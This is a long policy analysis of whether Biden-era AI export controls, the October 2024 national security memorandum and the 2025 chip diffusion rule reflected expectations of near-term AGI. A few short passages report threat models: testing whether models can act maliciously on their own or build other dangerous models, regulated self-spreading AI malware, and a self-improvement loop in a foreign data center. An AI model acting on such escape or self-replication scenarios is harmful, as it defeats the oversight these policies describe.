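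The critics disagree about when AGI began to influence the policy. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, says that a general worry about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a fear that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages", and that the October 2022 controls followed. Transformer says that concern about AGI partly drove the whole strategy, but that key officials became increasingly concerned after ChatGPT came out. By then the controls were already in force, and The Wire China reports that Biden had signed off on them by early 2022. (Transformer also says that the 2022 controls covered model weights, which is wrong.) If the concern grew mainly after ChatGPT, it is a much better explanation for why the administration kept tightening the controls than for why it imposed them.

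The policy openly targeted AI from the beginning. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the 2022 controls, described them as a policy on AI and semiconductors, and The Wire China reported that officials already saw America's lead in AI as critical to national security. That view is enough to explain why the government would restrict AI chips, even if officials held no secret belief in AGI.

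In Sullivan's account, AI also became more important over time. He says the controls were at first meant to be selective and to leave alone chips for things like gaming. He called this approach "small yard, high fence", which The Wire China explains as powerful protections for a small number of critical technologies. He says large language models then "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard". He didn't say that his team had AGI in mind when it expanded the controls, but expectations about powerful AI clearly affected the later ones.

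Labenz had noticed the same drift and liked it less. He told Sullivan that defenders of the controls had first talked about denying China cutting-edge military uses, then about denying it frontier models, and lately about making sure America could run ten times as many AI workers. He thought an ordinary person in China might see that as an attempt to deny them an AI doctor. Sullivan replied that the aim was still a security advantage and he didn't believe the controls would have that effect.

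Toner argues that the reasons for the controls changed because people in Washington never agreed on what the controls were for. One of the few things they could agree on was "China bad", so a measure that would hurt China could win support without agreement on its purpose. This seems the most believable account of how the controls came about. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 could support them alongside someone worried about nuclear simulations and someone who just wanted to be tough on Beijing, so the policy probably had no single reason behind it.

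The case for restricting chips depends more on AGI than the case for restricting chipmaking equipment does. Toner thinks there is a "really straightforward, really solid case" for the equipment restrictions. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and without them China has to keep depending on American chips. She doubts that these restrictions antagonized China much, since its government had assumed by 2015 or earlier that the United States would try something similar. Restricting chips involves more trade-offs. Refusing to sell them gives up the dependence that the equipment controls are supposed to preserve, which is easier to justify if China would use the chips for something extremely dangerous in the next few years.

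When Trump approved the sale of certain advanced chips to China in December 2025, former Biden officials objected. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) responded that their concerns depended on superintelligence being imminent, and that AI progress had plateaued. Within months, the claim of a plateau looked wrong. The claim about the officials' concerns is only partly right, because Sullivan's reason for the controls doesn't depend on a short timeline.

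Another objection is that China may not be racing to build AGI. Transformer points out that AI+, the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state effort would require. This weakens the fear that China would reach AGI first but doesn't remove it, because the American government hasn't done this either, and American companies are pursuing AGI anyway. Several Chinese AI companies have the same ambition, as Transformer acknowledges, though with far less money.

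### Where officials got the idea

Transformer names a cluster of people and institutions that "appear to have shaped" the administration's thinking. The first is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its members included many industry insiders. In 2021 the commission warned that the country was unprepared for China's progress in AI. It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with AI companies, and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny had worked at the commission. Farrell thinks there is an excellent case that Schmidt is the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early 21st century.

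Schmidt's view of AGI changed quickly. In 2025 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI as capable as the world's top scientists was likely by the end of the decade. A few months later he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that it was uncertain how soon AGI could be achieved, and that Silicon Valley was too fixated on it. Buchanan still saw no sign of a slowdown late that year, so he wasn't relying on Schmidt's authority, whatever he had learned from him.

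WIRED traced the key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Farrell, Webster's article presents CSET as the place that brought together arguments about the importance of AGI and detailed research on chip supply chains. Toner's account complicates this a little, because she says CSET's research concentrated on chipmaking equipment, where the case for controls depends least on AGI.

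Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded CSET, connects much of this network. Transformer reports that the foundation also funded RAND, which Matheny went on to run, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic in 2025. Of these organizations, RAND has the weakest connection to the first controls, because Biden had approved them before Matheny got there. RAND could have had more influence on later policy.

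AI companies also made their case directly to officials. Transformer repeats a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Sullivan says he met the leaders of all the frontier labs while in office, but also AI skeptics, investors and academics. That was sensible, because people who run AI companies are an unusual sample. AI Now Institute cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. An official who listened only to the labs would never have guessed this. (The survey didn't settle the matter, of course, and the researchers could be wrong.)

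Buchanan's conviction came largely from the scaling laws paper, which was also an AI company's work, but other researchers, including competitors, could reproduce its measurements. Commercial motive is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt the paper than to doubt a chief executive who says AGI is two years away. But the paper gave Buchanan no date for AGI, and on that question the people around him could have influenced him more than the data did.

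Companies' financial interests in the chip controls also conflict. Nvidia had the most obvious stake in them and opposed them. According to Transformer, a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also fought stricter controls, while Anthropic wants them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it has a commercial reason to want them short of chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that lobbying can corrode national security and that his colleagues "were able to push back on that a fair amount". He is judging his own record, and he now advises Anthropic, but the controls did survive Nvidia's opposition.

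Who funds an argument is a poor guide to whether it is right, as Transformer's own funding shows. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation has thus paid for some of the research behind the chip controls and for an article attacking the idea that led to them.

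AI Now Institute's criticism is harder to answer with evidence about AI, because it is mainly about how talk of AGI affects other priorities. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it automatically outranks everything else. Schmidt, for example, has dismissed the climate impact of data centers by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute adds that warnings about existential risk also help the industry, by making its products look all-powerful and adding to the demand for export controls.

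Even if AGI is near, it could still be a bad reason to ignore pollution or discrimination. But that criticism fits Schmidt better than the Biden White House, whose 2023 order dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and fraud. Sullivan put the existential questions last. AI Now Institute has a stronger point about the export controls, since at least one of the people who laid the groundwork for them, Matheny, had studied existential risk professionally. His worry about catastrophe may well have helped produce a policy that companies like Anthropic now find useful, without his intending to help them.

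## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum

Much of the evidence that officials were betting on AGI comes from anonymous interviews and reporters' paraphrases. The Memorandum is stronger evidence, because officials wrote it while they were in office and agencies had to act on it. But many departments helped write it, so it may be more cautious than individual officials such as Buchanan were.

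### How officials drafted it

In its October 2023 executive order, the White House gave the national security advisor and the deputy chief of staff for policy, in effect Sullivan and Reed, 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to draft the memorandum. The draft had to cover how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI, with safeguards for people's rights and safety, and how to deal with adversaries' use of it. The drafters added passages on visas, computing power, spying on AI companies and where the technology was heading, none of which the instructions for the draft called for. Because the drafters chose to include them, these passages are better evidence of what they thought mattered than the required ones.

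A month before the deadline, Maher Bitar, the NSC's coordinator for intelligence and defense policy, said the NSC's lawyers would let him promise the memorandum for "this summer". He called it "a complex task", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New AI Nat'l Security Memo Coming This Summer, US Officials Say* (2024). He and Tarun Chhabra stressed the risk of theft from AI companies, and Chhabra said the government and the leading labs broadly agreed that they had to do more about it.

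Biden signed the Memorandum in October, about 90 days after the draft was due. If he had signed it in July, the tasks he gave agencies 90, 120 or 150 days to finish would have come due while he was still president.

The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long. Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies and found it more than twice as long as any other national security memorandum of Biden's except one, on critical infrastructure. Officials told the think tank CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired it. In CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston give the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that called for a huge arms buildup in response to the Soviet nuclear program. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, since Biden wasn't proposing an arms buildup. Another difference is that NSC-68 was about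 a weapon that already existed. The comparison shows how important officials thought AI was, but not how soon they expected it to become much more powerful.

### The "paradigm shift"

The opening section of *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) described "a paradigm shift within the AI field" that had happened mostly outside government. It said the shift rested on unprecedented concentrations of computing power, and that the government "must urgently consider" how the shift could transform national security.

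He said technological change was impossible to predict with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". He listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger training datasets. He concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

An official who expected AI to plateau could have accepted "may" but would have had trouble with "little sign of abating", so the passage goes slightly further than Sullivan did in his speech that day. It stops well short of Buchanan's "quite likely". It also gives computing power less credit than Buchanan does, since it lists algorithms and data separately.

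Caleb Withers read the passage as a reason to prepare. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, he wrote that these trends could probably continue, with developers training models on at least 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. He thought it would be "reckless" not to prepare for dramatic advances, even in areas where current models were disappointing. The passage reads more like a planning assumption of this kind than a forecast.

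The Memorandum was mainly about frontier models. CSIS points out that it mostly omits the technologies of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, which already had important military uses. Biden expected that a shared general-purpose system might replace many of the agencies' specialized tools.

Sam Bresnick of CSET doubted parts of this bet. He noted that the Memorandum named no military uses that would need the most advanced models, and that the potential uses of such models in military decisions and logistics were largely unproven. Small models that run on drones had many applications, but the Memorandum left them out. The Pentagon had a separate program for such technologies, called Replicator, so the omission doesn't mean officials had no interest in drones. Still, someone who expected general-purpose models to stop improving would probably have given them less space in the document.

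CSIS also sees the Memorandum as an explanation for the chip controls. Some allies had thought the administration's public reasons did not fully explain such a large change in trade policy. Allen and Goldston think the larger reason, mostly unstated until the Memorandum, was the strategic importance of frontier AI. Their reading supports the critics who suspected the public case had left something out, but not the claim that the missing reason was AGI.

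### AGI, dates and loss of control

The Memorandum's public text doesn't use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". Biden gave no year by which he expected AI to reach any particular level. He came closest when he ordered tests of "current and near-future AI systems". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) went a little further, describing the Memorandum's "fundamental premise" as the idea that advances at the frontier would have significant implications for national security "in the near future". This is a modest forecast, since better AI-assisted hacking would be enough to make it true.

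Biden didn't discuss the possibility of people losing control of an AI system in the memorandum. He did say that AI could do harm without anyone intending it, and his definition of AI safety included the "unintended behavior" of models. His list of nine kinds of risk from agencies' own use of AI included privacy violations, discrimination, poor performance and leaks of training data. These are mostly problems with systems that people misuse or trust too much.

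One instruction differs from the others because it describes something close to the self-improving system that Webster's sources worried about. Biden told the AI Safety Institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behavior autonomously, and whether they could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". At least one drafter evidently took the idea of an AI building other dangerous AIs seriously enough to include it in a presidential instruction, but it takes up only a few words in a list that also includes hacking and biological weapons.

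Officials may have kept their most dramatic expectations for the classified annex, but the annex is mainly about adversaries, so it is unlikely to contain a general forecast about AGI. They may also have left such a forecast out because it would have been hard to get every department to agree to it.

Another passage suggests that the drafters weren't sure how long the current approach to AI would last. Biden wanted to protect "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a model. He said these include model weights under the dominant approach, but future approaches might depend on something else.

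### What agencies had to do, and when

Biden left office 88 days after he signed the Memorandum. The table lists the main deadlines in the Memorandum and in the framework he issued with it.

| Days | Date | What was due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | November 23, 2024 | A working group on how the Pentagon and intelligence agencies buy AI |
| 45 | December 8, 2024 | A coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers |
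| 60 | December 23, 2024 | A chief AI officer and an AI governance board at every agency covered by the framework |
| 90 | January 22, 2025 | A review of intelligence priorities, and a meeting on faster visas |
| 120 | February 21, 2025 | The ability to run classified tests of models for hacking, and progress toward nuclear tests |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | Tests of at least two frontier models before release, and safeguards for high-impact uses |
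| 210 | May 22, 2025 | Recommendations on buying AI, and a plan for classified biological and chemical tests |
| 270 | July 21, 2025 | The first annual reports on test results |
| 540 | April 17, 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Only the first three rows fall within Biden's term, and they cover setting up groups and appointing people. The 90-day tasks came due two days after he left. McKenzie (2024), in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, pointed out this problem the day after the signing, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that everything due after January 20 would depend on the next administration. Biden was no longer running, so the drafters knew a new president would inherit most of the work whoever won. They also asked for annual reports for at least five years, so they expected the work to continue until about 2030.

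The White House announced that collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI companies was now "a top-tier intelligence priority". The phrase comes from the fact sheet, though McKenzie attributed it to the Memorandum. In the Memorandum's public text, Biden only told the NSC staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days and recommend changes. The annex may contain a firmer order. Biden also gave the intelligence agencies 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain, and told the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to secrets about training AI.

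Janet Egan of CNAS wrote that America's lead in computing power would mean little if a rival could steal the finished models. This argument gets stronger as models become more capable. But even someone who didn't believe in AGI had reason to want better security at AI companies. CSIS recalls that criminals who broke into Nvidia stole chip designs and the usernames and passwords of more than 71,000 employees.

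Biden divided the testing of AI models among agencies by subject. The AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified testing, which was voluntary for the companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government systems, would run classified tests of whether models could help hackers. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, would run classified tests for nuclear and radiological dangers. Once its testing program was running, the department had to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

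Biden gave the agencies 210 days just to write a plan for classified biological and chemical tests. The plan had to include ways to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons research, which may partly explain a deadline that seems slow for some of the worst dangers on the list. The institute's first unclassified tests, which also covered biological and chemical weapons, were due a month earlier.

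Tests for hacking and weapons knowledge made sense even for the models of 2024. A test of whether a model can build other dangerous models is much less useful if no model will be able to do that soon. This test is the provision most closely tied to short timelines, but it also required few resources, so it could be a worthwhile precaution even if such models were quite unlikely to arrive soon. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due within a year for which the institute was fully or partly responsible, and warned that it lacked the money and staff for them.

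Biden wanted the military and intelligence agencies to get the newest models faster. The working group had 210 days to send recommendations to the council that writes federal purchasing rules, and the council then had to "consider" proposing changes. Even if everyone met the deadlines, most of a year could pass before a rule changed, which was slow for anyone who expected AGI in two years. But purchasing law limits how quickly a president can act, and Biden told agencies to speed up security approvals in the meantime.

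Paul Scharre of CNAS argued for faster purchases on grounds that hold for almost any timeline for powerful AI. He wrote that if the best American labs are 18 to 24 months ahead of China, but the Pentagon is 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in using AI, the lead "doesn't amount to much". CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because officials had known about these obstacles for years and agencies had struggled to remove them.

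Biden declared it a national security priority to let foreigners with advanced AI skills enter and work in the United States. He told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use "all available legal authorities" to bring them in quickly. The national security advisor had 90 days to convene agencies to "explore" ways to speed up visa processing, including by reducing the extra security reviews that delay applicants.

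Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS called this a bold statement for an election season. She noted that Biden mentioned developing American talent only briefly, with no specific measures in that part of the text, and that training people at home takes a long time. This may hint that the White House expected powerful AI soon. But a country that wants to keep its lead for twenty years also has good reason to recruit the best scientists. Scharre called America's barriers to skilled immigration its "biggest own-goal" in the competition over AI.

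Biden also told the National Science Foundation to keep sharing computing power with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers through a pilot program. Using scarce chips this way suggests that the government had goals besides reaching AGI first. The White House argued that AI was moving too fast and was too complex for the country to rely exclusively on a few large firms.

### Limits on the government's own use

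The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) came out on the same day. It applied to every kind of AI in national security systems, not just frontier models, and officials could update it without a new presidential memorandum. Under its rules, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights
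- infer someone's religion, race or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

The framework classed a second group of uses as "high-impact", such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, or labeling someone a suspected terrorist. Agencies could continue these uses if they weighed the benefits against the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions, checked it for bias, trained its operators and kept a person accountable. This group also included malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that could make it spread by itself. This was one of the few places where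 officials considered a system that might escape its users' control, and they chose to regulate it rather than ban it. The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive.

In July 2024, more than a dozen civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to Sullivan and other officials to ask for robust safeguards, according to SpaceDaily. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* reported that the dangers under discussion included mass surveillance and lethal autonomous devices.

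The framework addressed some of these concerns, but it had large gaps. Some of its bans covered only "unlawful" acts, which were already illegal. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive any safeguard for high-impact uses for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security advisor within three days, but the public would see only yearly totals.

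On the White House press call before the release, a reporter from Defense One cited a new paper in which researchers at the AI Now Institute argued that commercial AI tools make too many errors for national security work. They also argued that some of these tools learn from personal data, which Americans produce in unusual amounts and anyone can buy. An official replied that agencies would have to approve each system for its purpose, that they were still running pilots and experiments, and that a group of lawyers was working through new legal problems. Another reporter asked whether the United States would join a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The officials did not commit to joining one, and pointed to the Pentagon directive and to a declaration on responsible military use that around 60 countries had signed.

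The White House team argued mainly that clear limits would make agencies adopt AI faster, because people who don't know what the rules allow tend not to experiment. CSIS found this plausible, since officials in large bureaucracies worry about breaking rules they have never heard of. But the argument applies only to limits that remove doubt. A ban on something useful slows adoption even if it is clear, so the team was probably also accepting some delay to protect people's rights.

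### What happened to it

When Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 order, he left the Memorandum that came from it in place. A few days later the White House ordered an immediate review of everything officials had done under the old order, including the Memorandum. It stayed in force until June 5, 2026, after even its 540-day deadline had passed. Biden was president for only 88 of its 589 days. Its survival doesn't prove that agencies carried it out, because, as Shaw had pointed out, a president can quietly tell them to ignore parts of such a document without rescinding it.

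Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, also canceled Biden's "associated guidance," which would include the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused Biden of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and making them dependent on single vendors. The first complaint presumably refers to rules such as the instruction to chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion. The second is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, in which Biden asked for simpler purchasing so that inexperienced companies could compete and the government could choose from a wide range of systems.

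Trump kept several of Biden's aims in the new document, telling agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly, help AI companies protect their technology, hire technical experts and plan for more computing power. He dropped the detailed list of banned uses and the passages on foreign talent, and added a general prohibition on using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. He gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on how agencies may use AI. He also demanded that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval.

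Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, wrote for CFR that the new approach moves testing from a civilian standards agency into the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI in Biden's Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" for those agencies. The privacy group EPIC disagreed. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Both judgments can be right, since Horowitz looked mainly at who is accountable for military AI, while EPIC looked at protections for the public.

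Three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump set up a voluntary system for assessing how well frontier models can hack, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Klare interpreted the two documents together as a turn toward more caution. The Trump administration had spent its first months dismantling Biden's AI policy, but it came to want faster purchases, safer labs and some testing of models. These measures evidently appeal to people who disagree about much else, so Biden's support for them is poor evidence that he or his advisers expected AGI soon. Trump's memorandum doesn't mention AGI either.

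## The January 2025 rule on exporting chips and model weights

Most of the Memorandum's burden fell on government staff. The diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department announced a week before Biden left office, would have cost American companies sales and offended many friendly governments. Measures with larger drawbacks are better evidence of what officials believed, so it matters which parts of this rule would have been worth those drawbacks even if powerful AI were still decades away.

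### Where the chips could go

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wrote the rule. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement for most countries (BIS, 2025).

| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No license needed if the buyer is based in the group and signs a certification |
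| Capped countries | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | BIS would normally approve licenses until the country reached its cap, then deny them |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | BIS would normally deny licenses |

A buyer's home country mattered as much as the destination. A Chinese company's data center in Germany got the Chinese treatment.

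BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. To find a chip's TPP, take the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, and multiply by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

(It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so the score comes out the same.) Each capped country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027:

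790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That was the total for all three years, though chips that had arrived before 2025 didn't count toward it. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) gets nearly the same number of chips and puts their cost at roughly $1.25 billion.

The same arithmetic works for the other limits in the rule:

| Limit | TPP | H100s, roughly |
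| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Highest possible cap for a country that gave the United States security assurances | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

Small orders needed no license and didn't count toward a country's cap. This helped universities and start-ups but left a gap, because thirty unrelated buyers could together import slightly more in one year than their country's three-year cap. Buyers had to certify that they were within the small-order limit, and BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a smuggler would have needed companies that looked unrelated. Buchanan's worry about Chinese buyers working through subsidiaries applies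 here too.

### Trusted operators

The country cap was also much looser than it looks, because it didn't apply to data center operators that BIS had approved in advance. BIS offered two kinds of approval.

A company based in the United States or a listed ally could apply for a universal authorization, which let it build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the listed allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

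An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could put up to 250,000 in capped countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them. The company could therefore install more chips in the United Arab Emirates, for example, than the country's national cap, and several American companies could do so at once. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of answers for exporters, confirmed that these chips would not count against the host country's cap.

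A company based in a capped country could apply for a national authorization, which covered one country at a time. By 2027, an authorized company could hold more than six times the ordinary national cap in that country.

Approved operators had to accept a long list of conditions. They could have no ties to the Chinese military and had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and networking equipment. They had to report the location of their chips twice a year. The physical security requirements were detailed enough to include a ban on windows in the server core and a 15-minute response time if a site relied on intruder alarms instead of roving guards.

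The most important condition limited what approved operators could do with the chips. Without permission, an operator could not train a model above the rule's threshold in a capped country, or rent computing power to a company based in one for training such a model. It could run finished models there, sell access to them, and adapt them with further training that took no more than a quarter of the operations of the original training. The capped countries could therefore use the best American AI but would have had trouble making their own.

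### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted exports of model weights, which the 2022 chip controls had not covered. The new control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations (about 1.2 million petaflop-days, the unit used in the 2020 scaling paper). Companies based in the United States or a listed ally could move such weights to secure facilities outside the embargoed countries without a license. BIS would normally refuse licenses for recipients based anywhere else.

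The control covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad using advanced chips subject to American export rules. Without this extension, a company could have avoided the control by training its model overseas.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt regardless of size. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, since restricting a model achieves little when an equally good one is freely available. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved.

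According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS had determined that training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Buchanan and his colleagues had brought this theory to Washington in 2021, and the rule put it in the Code of Federal Regulations. One weakness of the theory, and therefore of the rule, was that a developer with better data could stay under 10^26 operations and still build a model as good as one above it.

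### The reasons BIS gave

The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) opens with the risks and benefits of advanced models. It cautiously forecasts that performance improvements "may continue as AI developers increase the scale and efficiency of their models". Biden's forecast in the Memorandum was about as cautious. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, was less cautious in the press release, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), where he said that AI "will only grow more powerful".

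The numbers in the rule are better evidence of what officials expected than either statement. BIS let an approved national operator's limit grow eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, while the country caps didn't grow at all. Officials therefore seem to have expected a huge expansion in demand for AI chips and wanted almost all of it to go through companies they had vetted.

In the rule's preamble, BIS warned of weapons, hacking, military and intelligence uses, and mass surveillance. It relied on a February 2024 threat assessment by the intelligence agencies and an April 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security. The agency's main example was a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could give people without expertise the instructions and troubleshooting needed to make a weapon cheaply.

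None of this requires AGI. But the example is a poor fit for the control, because specialized biology models take far less compute than general-purpose ones. Biden's October 2023 order had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the export rule's. BIS didn't include that lower threshold, so the rule would have covered a very large chatbot capable in biology but not a small model built only for biology.

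To prevent theft of model weights, BIS required operators to store controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. For a terabyte of weights, this applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet. These were serious precautions, but operators had a year, until January 15, 2026, to comply with the main security requirements. Security work at this level is slow, so the delay doesn't prove much, but it gives little sign that BIS feared a decisive model would be stolen within months.

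In the press release, Sullivan emphasized that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and "closely allied countries", while helping American AI spread around the world. He also mentioned the danger of countries getting around the existing controls. This aim was broader than stopping China from buying chips through Malaysia, because it concerned where anyone would build the most capable models.

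### Which parts needed powerful AI to be near

The rule's caps ended in 2027, within the period in which Buchanan and Sullivan thought powerful AI might arrive. BIS said a three-year plan would give industry some predictability, and that security needs and the AI industry were changing too much to set limits for later years. Other details of the rule fit that explanation. It had no expiry date, BIS planned to review the caps annually with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the rule cut the usual life of an export license for these chips from four years to one. These choices suggest that officials expected fast change and didn't trust their own forecasts beyond a few years. They don't suggest that officials expected the contest to be over by 2027 or had a particular year in mind for AGI.

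The weight control looks more speculative because it covered almost no models when BIS announced it. But BIS only had to believe that training runs would keep growing for a few more months, and they did. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released a month after the announcement. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

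The exemption for open weights is some evidence that the rule was not a bet on AGI. If a company had published a model that could help people build biological weapons, BIS would have had no control over it, and would have had to stop controlling closed models that were no better. An official who thought such models were imminent and catastrophic should have strongly opposed this exemption. Perhaps officials assumed that the leading companies would keep their best models private for commercial reasons, in which case the exemption would have done little to weaken the controls.

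The caps on friendly states are the part that depends most on the future. In early 2025 a cap of 49,900 H100s was not much of an obstacle to building a frontier model. If a country put all of them in one place and got 40% of their theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 59 days:

49,900 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) ≈ 5 million seconds

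If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, close to the trend at the time, they would be 64 times as large after three years, and the same chips would need about ten years to complete one. The cap would therefore be only a mild inconvenience unless training runs kept growing, in which case it would be an almost total barrier.

(Harithas makes a related point by converting the cap into newer chips, which gives 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 of its GB300s, and describes this as the cap shrinking. That is a bit misleading. Fewer chips do the same amount of work, so a capped country loses nothing in absolute terms. It falls behind because everyone else keeps buying more.)

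The caps assume that compute will keep growing and remain important, which is a weaker assumption than AGI. But they also began to alienate countries such as India and the Gulf states immediately. Harithas writes that this may be an acceptable trade if the United States believes AGI is two or three years away and the risk of its spread is severe. If it wants long-term control over the world's AI, he thinks the approach may be "too heavy-handed and self-defeating". India and the Gulf states mostly couldn't find other suppliers or help create them within three years, but they could within twenty.

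Smuggling is a reason for the caps regardless of when powerful AI arrives. Harithas describes them partly as an admission that the United States can't police every data center, so it tried to leave fewer spare chips in circulation that could reach China. That is a decent argument for a cap on Malaysia or Singapore, but a weaker one for a cap on Switzerland. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (Gibson Dunn, 2025) gives the rule as an example of a broad interagency process, so officials' motives probably differed, with some wanting the caps because they expected powerful AI soon and others because they were tired of chasing smugglers.

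### Sullivan on training in the Gulf

Sullivan defended a stricter version of the idea after he left office. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would limit chip sales to the Gulf to avoid depending on it for computing power. When Labenz suggested that someone might start a self-improvement loop in a five-gigawatt Saudi data center, Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that leading frontier training runs should happen in the United States and not in the Gulf "or in a lot of other countries too".

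The diffusion rule would have allowed such training in any of the 18 listed allies, so Sullivan went further on this point in the interview than his administration had in the rule. The five-gigawatt data center Labenz imagined would also have exceeded the rule's limits. If each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the data center could run about 3.6 million of them, eleven times what an approved Saudi operator could have held in the country in 2027.

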